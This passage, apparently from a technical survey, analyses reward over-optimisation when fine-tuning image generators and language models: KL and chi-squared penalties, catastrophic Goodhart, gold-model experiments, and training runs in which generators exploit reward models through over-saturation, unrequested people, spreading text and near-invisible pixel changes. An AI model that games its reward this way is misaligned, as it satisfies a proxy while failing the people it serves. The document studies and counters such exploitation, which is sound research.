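The per-step formula adds up squared differences over all positions, so the penalty doesn't depend on where they are. A shift of 1 at 1% of the positions adds the same penalty as a shift of 0.1 at all of them, because 0.01 · 1² = 0.1². The penalty is also the same whether the larger shift repairs the lettering on a sign or ruins a patch of sky.

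A developer who wants to change the lettering but keep the scenery can't specify this by adjusting β. A high β penalises the repair as well as the damage, while a β low enough to allow the repair also reduces the penalty on drift in the scenery. Because the penalty squares each shift, a shift of 0.01 is penalised only a ten-thousandth as much as a shift of 1, so the penalty does little to stop a slight decline in quality across the whole background.

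More fundamentally, the KL penalty doesn't preserve a particular background because it compares distributions of pictures, and the reference model draws a different background for each starting noise. Replacing a desert with a meadow doesn't increase the penalty if the generator still draws deserts and meadows as often as before. During generation, the penalty compares the two models' next steps from the same half-finished image, so if an early step changes the layout slightly, later steps add no further penalty for keeping the new layout. The penalty favours the kinds of background that the reference model would draw, while a regional constraint compares the area outside the target region with one specific reference picture.

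The ordinary KL penalty gives every position in the picture equal weight, but the mathematics doesn't require this. The formula is already a sum over positions, so giving some of them more weight would be simple. Yang and colleagues divide the credit for a reward among patches of the picture, but they keep the ordinary KL penalty in their objective.

### Where real generators depart from the formula

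Adding the per-step penalty to the reward doesn't lead to p* in most image generators. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, trace this to the starting noise. Training changes the denoising steps but not the distribution of the noise they start from, so the generator has to balance reward against penalty separately for each starting noise, with its own Z each time instead of the single Z that p* has for all pictures.

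The difference can be large. If exploits could arise from only one starting noise in a thousand, they could never make up more than 0.1% of the pictures, even at β = 0.25, where p* gives them 72%. The bias would help in that case, but it would limit improved images in the same way if they also depended on particular starting noises. If the sampler adds no noise of its own, the starting noise completely determines the picture, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that training with this penalty then has no effect. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) notes that the bias is largest for flow matching, which samples deterministically.

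Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias with a "memoryless" noise schedule. During fine-tuning, the sampler adds so much noise early that the finished picture no longer depends on the starting noise. The optimum is then p*, and after fine-tuning the generator can sample without added noise again.

The reference model can also be a poor guide. If two pictures have the same reward but the reference model makes one of them far less often, p* keeps that imbalance, whether or not it reflects a difference in quality. He and colleagues object to this and argue that only pictures with misleadingly high rewards need a penalty. These pictures are hard to identify, so they look for disagreement between several reward models.

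Developers usually sample with classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on each denoising step and improves the pictures. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that if the penalty uses the reference model without guidance, it can pull the fine-tuned generator towards worse pictures than the original model produced with guidance.

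Researchers disagree over which images to measure drift on. Fan and colleagues saw an advantage in measuring it on the new generator's own samples, since a fixed set of old images can't show what the new generator has started to do. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, see measuring on those samples as the weakness of the usual penalty. As the generator drifts, it produces half-finished images unlike any in the reference model's training, and the reference model's predictions for them become unreliable. Both models may then predict the same bad next step, which incurs no penalty. In one of their video experiments, noise textures appeared even though the KL divergence had stabilised. They instead propose measuring drift on real data or on samples made by the reference model.

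Both sides have a point. Old pictures can't reveal a new kind of fault, while a reference model may fail to recognise one.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Even an exact penalty against a good reference model can fail if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the reference model's scores have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some distribution reaches the target within the limit.

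Suppose the probability that a score exceeds t is 1/t³, and we raise it to 1/t. With t = 100, one picture in a hundred scores above 100, which adds about 1.5 to the average score, and the KL divergence is 0.08. With t = 10,000, only one picture in 10,000 scores above t. The average still rises by about 1.5, but the divergence is only 0.002. An exploit at higher scores can therefore produce the same average gain with less divergence.

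If true quality is light-tailed, it can't improve much when the KL divergence is this small. The score could therefore rise without limit while true quality stays at the reference model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem proves that such generators exist but doesn't show that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues extend it to language models by assuming that each choice fully determines the next state and that the reward depends only on the finished output. Denoising has the same structure, apart from the random starting noise.

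Kwa and colleagues also prove that true quality under p* grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that true quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, true quality has no upper bound, and the scores are continuously distributed. Independence is the doubtful condition. In one of their counterexamples, the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among mediocre outputs, so selecting the highest scores selects mediocre outputs. They suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues saw.

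For many image rewards, heavy tails are not the main concern. The artefact score, the text-reading check and the object-counting score all have upper limits, so they can't have heavy upper tails. Preference scores without a limit might, but Kwa and colleagues tested only two reward models, both for text, and those looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of these reward models would score extremely highly. A language model that produced the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the reference model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

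If true quality is also bounded, a small KL divergence gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the reward. By Pinsker's inequality, average quality on a scale from 0 to 1 can't fall by more than √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a fall of at most 0.1. At a divergence of 2 the guarantee is useless, because it allows quality to fall from 1 to 0. The exploit example has bounded rewards with no heavy tail, but it still goes wrong once β is low enough.

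### Chi-squared divergence as an alternative

A different measure of drift can penalise rare exploits more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that if the reward's tails are sub-Weibull, a penalty based on Rényi divergence with parameter α above 1 keeps the score bounded at any fixed amount of divergence. Sub-Weibull tails include some heavy tails, but not the 1/t³ tail in the example above.

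Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E[ p(x) / p₀(x) ] − 1

where the average is over the fine-tuned generator's pictures. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. At β = 0.25, exploits are about 7,200 times as common as in the reference model. Each one contributes 7,200 to the average in χ², but only 8.9 to the average in KL. As β goes from 1 to 0.25, the KL divergence rises from 0.08 to 6.5, and χ² from 0.22 to about 5,170.

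Their theorem assumes that the score has a positive correlation ρ with true quality across the reference model's outputs, and that the new model never produces anything the reference model couldn't. Then

(gain in true quality) / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in score) / σ_score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

where each σ is a standard deviation across the reference model's outputs. In the exploit example, this guarantees a gain in true quality of at least 0.12 at β = 1, and the actual gain is 0.13. At β = 0.25 it allows a loss of up to 0.58, which is almost exactly the loss that occurs.

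The theorem suggests subtracting λ · √χ² from the reward, with λ = σ_score · √(1 − ρ²). In the example, λ is 0.04, and the best distribution would contain about 98% improved images and 2% exploits. With a KL penalty, no value of β gives more than about 55% improved images.

But the developer has to know ρ. A few thousand pictures from the reference model would probably contain no exploits, and without exploits the score matches true quality perfectly. The developer would therefore estimate ρ as 1, which makes λ zero and removes the penalty. A cautious developer would set λ higher than the value calculated from the sample. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the right-hand side may be negative for every generator that differs from the reference model.

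Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on a language model and in four simulated environments, but not on images. For the language model, they used a larger reward model to stand in for true quality. The median result was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.37 for the original model and 9.16 after training without a penalty. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the 0.27 by which results with the KL penalty varied between runs, and much smaller than the benefit of using either penalty.

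Like the KL penalty, chi-squared divergence does not account for where in the image a change occurs. For a single denoising step, it equals e^(‖μ − μ₀‖²/σ²) − 1, which depends on the same sum of squared differences as the KL penalty. To protect the background more than the lettering, a developer has to add a mask that marks the pixels training should change.

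## Experiments with a simulated judge

The formulas so far don't give the point at which a real model's quality starts to fall. Finding that point with human raters would take a great many ratings at each of many stages of training, because the differences between stages are small. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these ratings by using a second reward model in place of the raters. They worked with language models, but the design suits any generator, and researchers have since tried versions of it on images.

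### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model they called the gold model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on human preferences. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as better. The researchers produced 100,000 such comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model, which took no part in the optimisation. Within the experiment the gold score is true quality by definition, so measuring quality takes only computing time.

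The experiments used two optimisation methods. The first was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, in most runs without a KL penalty. The second was best-of-n sampling, which does not change the model's weights. The model writes n answers to an instruction, and the one with the highest proxy score is the output. The ImageReward test that kept the best of 64 pictures also used best-of-n sampling.

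For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model has an exact formula. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n makes that answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and the average logarithm of this ratio is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9. The largest test, with n = 60,000, reached 10.0.

### The shape of the fall

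As optimisation went on, the gold score rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's average gold score set to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted the curves

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement for best-of-n, and β controls how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd. The gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value when d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, these points are at d = 2 and d = 4.

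| d | Answers per question (n) | Gold score if β were 0 | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these values, it is easy to go past the peak, but losing all of the improvement over the original model takes 24 million answers per question. Even at n = 60,000, the chosen answers would still be better than the original model's.

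For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The same α and β would put it at about 20, but the fitted values differ between the two methods, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is ten times safer. Gao and colleagues did find that it moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain or the same damage. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. KL divergence therefore doesn't show how over-optimised a model is unless one also knows the optimisation method.

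Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The peak came at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

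The formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels would raise the gold score. If developers retrain the proxy k times along the way, each time on new judgements, the final score should rise by β·d·log k. Gao and colleagues didn't test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances d add up.

### Why noise alone can't explain it

If the proxy's only fault is independent, normally distributed noise, average true quality rises linearly with the score, as the earlier formula implies. When quality and noise both have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.5 and an average true quality of 1.8. For 1,000 answers, these averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3, so true quality does not peak.

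In this model, d is also a natural scale because the highest of n normally distributed scores grows roughly with the square root of log n, and so roughly with d. Noise alone would give a nearly straight line with a lower slope than the proxy's, as in the third column of the table. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to noise, and most of the downward bend, β, to unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

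The observed fall means that at least one assumption of the noise model is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Independent errors with heavy tails could also produce a peak, with quality then falling back towards its starting level. Under best-of-n, though, quality couldn't fall below that level, because when errors are independent of quality, a better answer is always at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one. When best-of-n makes answers worse than the original model's, the proxy must be overrating bad answers in particular.

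### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with KL penalties of different strengths. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given distance, the penalised models had higher proxy scores, but their gold scores were not measurably higher.

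If this result holds generally, a penalty can keep a model from passing the peak in gold score but can't raise that peak. A developer who could see the gold score wouldn't need a penalty, because they could stop training at the peak. Real developers can't see it, and choosing the strength of the penalty is no easier than choosing when to stop. The result is also consistent with the formula for the best distribution under a penalty, where β determines how far the distribution moves along a fixed path away from the reference model.

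Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They mostly used PPO's default settings and tested one size of language model with one size of proxy. PPO also limits how much the model changes at each update, which seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they couldn't explain why. Later tests on image generators are better evidence of how the penalty affects images.

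### Later work on text

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the main curves with openly available models and a different gold model. Over-optimisation under best-of-n was hard to see at the values of n that were computationally feasible, so the experiment had to mislabel 25% of the comparisons to make the fall in gold score clear. A developer with a decent proxy and a small n may never reach the point where the gold score peaks.

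The rule for choosing the winner also affects over-optimisation. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true reward under best-of-n eventually fell as n grew. A softer rule, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, recovered much of the loss. The proxies in the paper's synthetic test were designed to be wrong at the very top of their range, where a softer rule helps most.

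The pattern also occurs with scores that aren't learned from comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training a language model on medical questions with a checklist of criteria as the reward. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

Doing without a reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. The formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty can be turned round to give the reward in terms of probabilities:

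r(x) = β · log( p(x) / p₀(x) ) + constant

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the usual formula for choices between two outputs, where the constant cancels, and trains the model directly on the preference data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person, instead of using a gold score.

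This win rate also rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest hardly did so when trained with IPO, one of the related methods. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

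Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference data constrains the model. Suppose one person prefers answer 1 to answer 2, another prefers answer 2, and the reference model gives both the same probability. Any model that keeps the two equally likely then fully satisfies DPO's training objective, whether it gives them 50% each or 1% each with 98% on a third answer that nobody has judged. Developers also apply such methods to image generators.

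### How much optimisation the data can support

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues extended the gold-model results to a question that Gao's curves had left untidy, which is how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. With a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

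σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of any other answer, so the best possible result is to pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m normal draws is at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. In practice, K should grow in line with log(pM), since a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

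To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score along each curve. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Returns therefore diminish very quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling the data from there would add less than 3%.

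The evidence for the √(log M) form is weaker than the fit suggests. For the same proxy, log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it explained slightly more than √(log M) did. √(log M) did fit better for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human preferences or train any language model against the proxies. Their second method only reweighted answers that the original model had already written. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed for the four prompts they examined.

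The theory doesn't predict the fall in gold score after the peak. Its proofs assume an ideal proxy, equal to the average gold score given all the information in the comparisons. With such a proxy, any policy's expected gold score equals its expected proxy score, so over-optimisation can't occur. The formula therefore describes only the height of the peak. The gold score falls after it because real proxies are worse than the ideal one.

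### Gold models for pictures

*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) reports an early version of this experiment with images. The simulated judge, or gold model, was an image classifier whose last layer had been replaced with random weights, and it happened to favour colourful natural scenes. A proxy was trained on the gold model's scores for a standard set of small photographs. The proxy's gradient then steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 towards a target score, without fine-tuning the generator's weights. Higher targets raised the predicted score but widened the gap between it and the gold score. The pictures grew more colourful and eventually deteriorated.

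Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) came closer to Gao's design in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. Their gold model was the LAION aesthetics predictor, which labelled 255,490 images. They trained a smaller proxy on these labels and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the proxy by direct reward fine-tuning. Because the LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, they added a vision-language model to check whether each picture contained the requested animal. A picture scored zero if the animal was missing.

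| Stage of training | Average gold score with the check | Pictures that failed the check | Average score of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.79 | 0 of 400 | 5.79 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 6.23 | 0 of 400 | 6.23 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 6.87 | 0 of 400 | 6.87 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 6.48 | 50 of 400 | 7.41 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.20 | 389 of 400 | 7.27 |

The second column shows the familiar rise and fall, but the drop is far steeper than in the text experiments. The last column, derived from the two before it, explains the drop. Pictures that still contained the right animal were more attractive at checkpoint 3 than at any earlier checkpoint, and the average fell only because other pictures had lost the animal. Without the added check, the gold model's scores would probably not have shown the collapse. The listed settings for this run include a KL penalty, which evidently didn't prevent it.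 Uehara and colleagues got better results by also lowering the proxy's score wherever its predictions were uncertain.

Most image researchers use a looser substitute, scoring the pictures with reward models that were not used in training. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) calls this cross-reward generalisation. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) used PickScore as the outside judge. PickScore's ratings rose with the proxy reward at first, then stalled or declined as the generator began to add unrequested people and drift towards an anime style.

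*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combined three outside scores into one, scaled so that the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 1.00. Training with Flow-GRPO on the GenEval object tests, without a KL penalty, raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.94 but lowered the combined score to 0.84. Training on text rendering lowered the combined score to 0.88. The outside scores were not used to label the proxy's training data, so a gap between them and the proxy shows that the scores differ, but not which is right.

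### What a simulated judge misses

Wang and colleagues' third run, on PickScore, shows that a set of outside scores can fail badly. The combined score rose to 1.16 and all three of its components went up, but the generated people had distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across random seeds. The near-identical faces are especially hard to catch, because a judge that sees one picture at a time can't detect repetition.

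Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their design is that it measures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, but not any mismatch between the gold model and what people want. One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a small proxy ranked a sponge highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy's top choice was a long sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55.

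The proxy and gold models may also share mistakes. In Uehara and colleagues' experiment, both used the same CLIP representation of each picture, so neither could detect a fault that CLIP doesn't capture. Measuring over-optimisation this way therefore probably underestimates it.

Damage outside the target region can also go undetected because a gold score is a single number for the whole picture. In the earlier two-attribute example, a picture with a poor foreground and a good background has a true value of 1.34, and so does a picture with the reverse. Even a perfect gold model would score these two pictures the same, so training could exchange one for the other without any visible change in the curve. A gold model could in principle score the subject and the background separately, but in these image experiments each judge gave one number per picture.

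## What training runs on image generators show

A gold score can show when pictures get worse, but not how. Researchers find out how by saving copies of a generator at several stages of training and looking at the pictures each copy makes from the same prompts. Hong and colleagues compared rewards this way in January 2026 and found that each reward changes the pictures differently.

### One generator, several rewards

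Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, a model that builds a picture piece by piece, as a language model writes a sentence, instead of removing noise. The copies trained on the same prompts but with different rewards. One used the preference score HPS, and another used the object detector Grounding DINO. A third used ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt, and a fourth used HPS and Grounding DINO together. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, during which the researchers tracked eight scores.

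| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetics | Object detection, match with the prompt | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Its own | HPS, aesthetics, image quality | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects |
| ORM | Its own | HPS, aesthetics, image quality | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects |

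The runs used the same starting model and prompts, so these differences probably come from the rewards. The 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro showed similar trends, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Training on the mixed reward gave steadier but smaller gains, and the pictures were still over-saturated.

The background became more vivid when the model was trained with HPS and plainer when it was trained with the detector. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* also reports missing backgrounds after training on object checks.

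The curves for HPS stop at step 1,200 because the scores collapsed soon afterwards. Over-optimisation would have left HPS high, since it was the training score, so if HPS also collapsed, the cause was a breakdown in training.

Some faults appeared under every reward. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They conclude that none of the rewards reliably detects implausible structure in objects, so the generator can earn high scores with badly formed ones.

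However, training may not have caused most of these faults. On EvalAlign, a separate automatic measure of faithfulness, the original 1-billion model scored 0.764, the HPS-trained copy 0.757 and the detector-trained copy 0.783. These small differences suggest that many of the faults predate training, which failed to remove them. That failure is still a weakness of the rewards, but it is not evidence of over-optimisation.

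### Testing the scores on clean and flawed pictures

The 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures test the rewards directly. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had judged which one contained artefacts. Ties again count as half in the accuracy column.

| Score | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy | Right when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 | 40% |
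| LAION aesthetics | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 74% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 78% |
| UnifiedReward (vision-language judge) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 78% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 68% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would typically score within 3 or 4 percentage points of 50%, as HPS and DeQA do. MANIQA and the aesthetics score are further below 50% than chance would easily produce, so training on them could favour flawed pictures.

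The last column, calculated from the counts, shows a different problem with the detector and the vision-language judges. They often gave both pictures the same score, although they were usually right when the scores differed. A detector that finds the handbag and the toaster in both pictures has no basis for giving a higher score to the one with the better-formed handbag. Ties also matter in training, because a reward that is the same for a clean picture and a flawed one doesn't train the generator to avoid the flaw.

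The handbag and toaster come from one of the published pairs, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster". HPS scored the clean picture 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. ORM scored them 0.60 and 1.0, while Grounding DINO scored both 0.9.

### A reward for the absence of artefacts

Hong and colleagues then built a reward for this gap, called ArtifactReward. It asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is

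p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The vision-language model itself needs no training. An automatic procedure improves the wording of the question instead, by collecting pictures on which the current wording fails, having a language model suggest revisions and keeping the versions that work best. About 200 labelled pictures were enough. One of the resulting questions mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

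ArtifactReward scored 0.80 on the pairs, with 161 right, 2 tied and 39 wrong. Excluding ties, it was right in 81% of pairs, compared with 78% for UnifiedReward, so most of its advantage over UnifiedReward comes from rarely giving a tie. The 0.80 may be too high, because Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept these pairs separate from the pictures used to improve the question.

A better test is to train with ArtifactReward as part of the reward. Hong and colleagues used WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge, and had GPT-4o rate the pictures.

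| Model | Realism (1 billion) | Aesthetics (1 billion) | Realism (7 billion) | Aesthetics (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Trained on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in both models. It also lowered aesthetics somewhat, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. Realism also rose when they added ArtifactReward to the detector or to ORM.

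The table also shows that training on HPS alone raised the smaller model's realism from 0.36 to 0.45, while the larger model became less realistic. Both ended at nearly the same level, as one would expect if a crude reward improves a poor generator but harms a good one. Two models are too few to establish this, and the measures conflict for the smaller one, whose EvalAlign faithfulness score fell slightly after HPS training.

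No people rated these pictures. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are vision-language models and may fail to detect the same faults, in which case the gain in realism would look larger than it is. Hong and colleagues always combined ArtifactReward with other rewards, so it isn't clear how well it would resist over-optimisation if a generator were trained on it alone.

### Unrequested people, new styles and spreading text

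Other training runs changed what the pictures showed. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* introduces a reward model built from a diffusion model, which scores a slightly noisy version of the latent instead of the finished picture. The paper reports that after 780 steps of training on this reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium added people the prompt hadn't requested, and its style drifted towards anime when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph or a realistic look.

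The researchers noticed that their reward model tends to score pictures with people higher, which would explain the extra people. They had trained it on about 800,000 comparisons from the dataset behind HPSv3. A generator trained against HPSv3 also added an unrequested person in the earlier example of the chef's hat and the snowball. The two reward models have different designs, so the preference for people may come from the data they share.

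In this run, the training score had already levelled off or begun to fluctuate by the time PickScore, the outside measure, stalled. A developer who relied on a widening gap between the two scores as a warning might have acted too late.

Two preference scores can also push the same generator in opposite directions. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching generator, with Flow-GRPO. With HPSv2 as the reward, picture quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe over-saturation, while the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the pictures became unnaturally dark.

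Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the drift towards darkness to the way GRPO turns tiny differences in score into large advantages. To test this, they replaced each picture's UnifiedReward score with its win rate, the share of other pictures in the group that it beats. The drift became much weaker, even though the reward model was the same.

The result is useful, but it doesn't confirm the paper's explanation. Even a tiny margin counts as a full win, and GRPO normalises win rates too, so small differences still produce large advantages. Win rates do limit the influence of a picture with an exceptionally high score. In a group of eight, the size used in the paper, one picture far ahead of seven equal ones would get an advantage of about 2.6 under ordinary scores. With win rates, the top picture gets only about 1.5 if all eight rates differ. This limit may instead explain the improvement, since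 a picture that exploits the reward model is likely to have an exceptionally high score.

Training a generator to render text does the clearest damage to the rest of the scene. Wang, Liang and colleagues show images from successive stages of this training, in which lettering takes up more and more of the frame until the generator produces correct text and little else. The GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52 as text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.94.

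They also looked at when the scenery disappears, using the model's estimate of the finished picture at each denoising step. In the first steps, the over-optimised model's estimates contained simple, uniform shapes, typically just the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, without the wider setting. In the last steps, it left noise and artefacts that the original model would have removed. Training had therefore changed both the layout and the fine detail, so a repair applied only to the last steps would come too late to restore the background.

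### Reward hacking as an adversarial attack

The faults so far are visible, but a generator can also raise its score through changes that people barely notice. In an adversarial attack on an image classifier, someone changes the classifier's output by altering many pixels by amounts too small to see. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that direct reward fine-tuning can exploit a reward model in the same way. The gradient shows how to alter each pixel to raise the score, whether or not anyone would see an improvement.

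They expect the problem to be worst where the score is sharp, meaning that a small change to the picture can lower it a lot. Their measure of sharpness is

S = E[ r(x) − min r(x + ε) ]

where r is the reward, x a generated picture and ε any change of total size below ρ. For small ρ this is roughly ρ times the length of the reward's gradient, so sharpness is essentially steepness.

Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked image sharpness during training. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, which they used in place of human preference. This fits their account but is weak evidence for it, because any two quantities that drift in opposite directions during training will have a strong negative correlation, even if neither affects the other.

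Their fix replaces the reward with the lowest score found near the picture:

r̃(x) = min r(x′), for x′ within distance ρ of x

Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so they shift the picture by ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest and take the gradient there. For small ρ this is about the same as maximising

r(x) − ρ · ‖∇r(x)‖

The generator therefore gains less from high scores that depend on a delicate pattern of pixels. Kim and Sim apply a similar shift to the generator's weights, which doesn't require retraining the reward model.

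The largest gain was with AlignProp, a form of direct reward fine-tuning that goes back through a random number of denoising steps.

| Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the HPS test prompts | HPSv2.1 (trained on this family) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp with the fix | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |

The fix raised the training score far more than ordinary AlignProp did, so much of its benefit may come from more effective training, not just from limiting over-optimisation. In the reported runs without the fix, PickScore never fell more than 0.34 below the original model's score, and ImageReward never fell at all, so by these measures there was little over-optimisation to correct. In a study with 17 raters, people preferred pictures made with the fix in 57% to 68% of comparisons, depending on the generator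 and the question. Kim and Sim say the study is too small for definite conclusions.

The paper's supplement reports results for each half of the fix separately. For AlignProp, shifting only the picture raised HPSv2.1 from 25.1 to 31.0, and shifting only the weights raised it to 31.6. The best ρ was 0.01. If that is the total size of the shift, as the formula implies, each colour value in a 512 × 512 picture moves by about a hundred-thousandth of the brightness range. It isn't obvious why so small a shift would matter so much, unless the score is extremely sharp.

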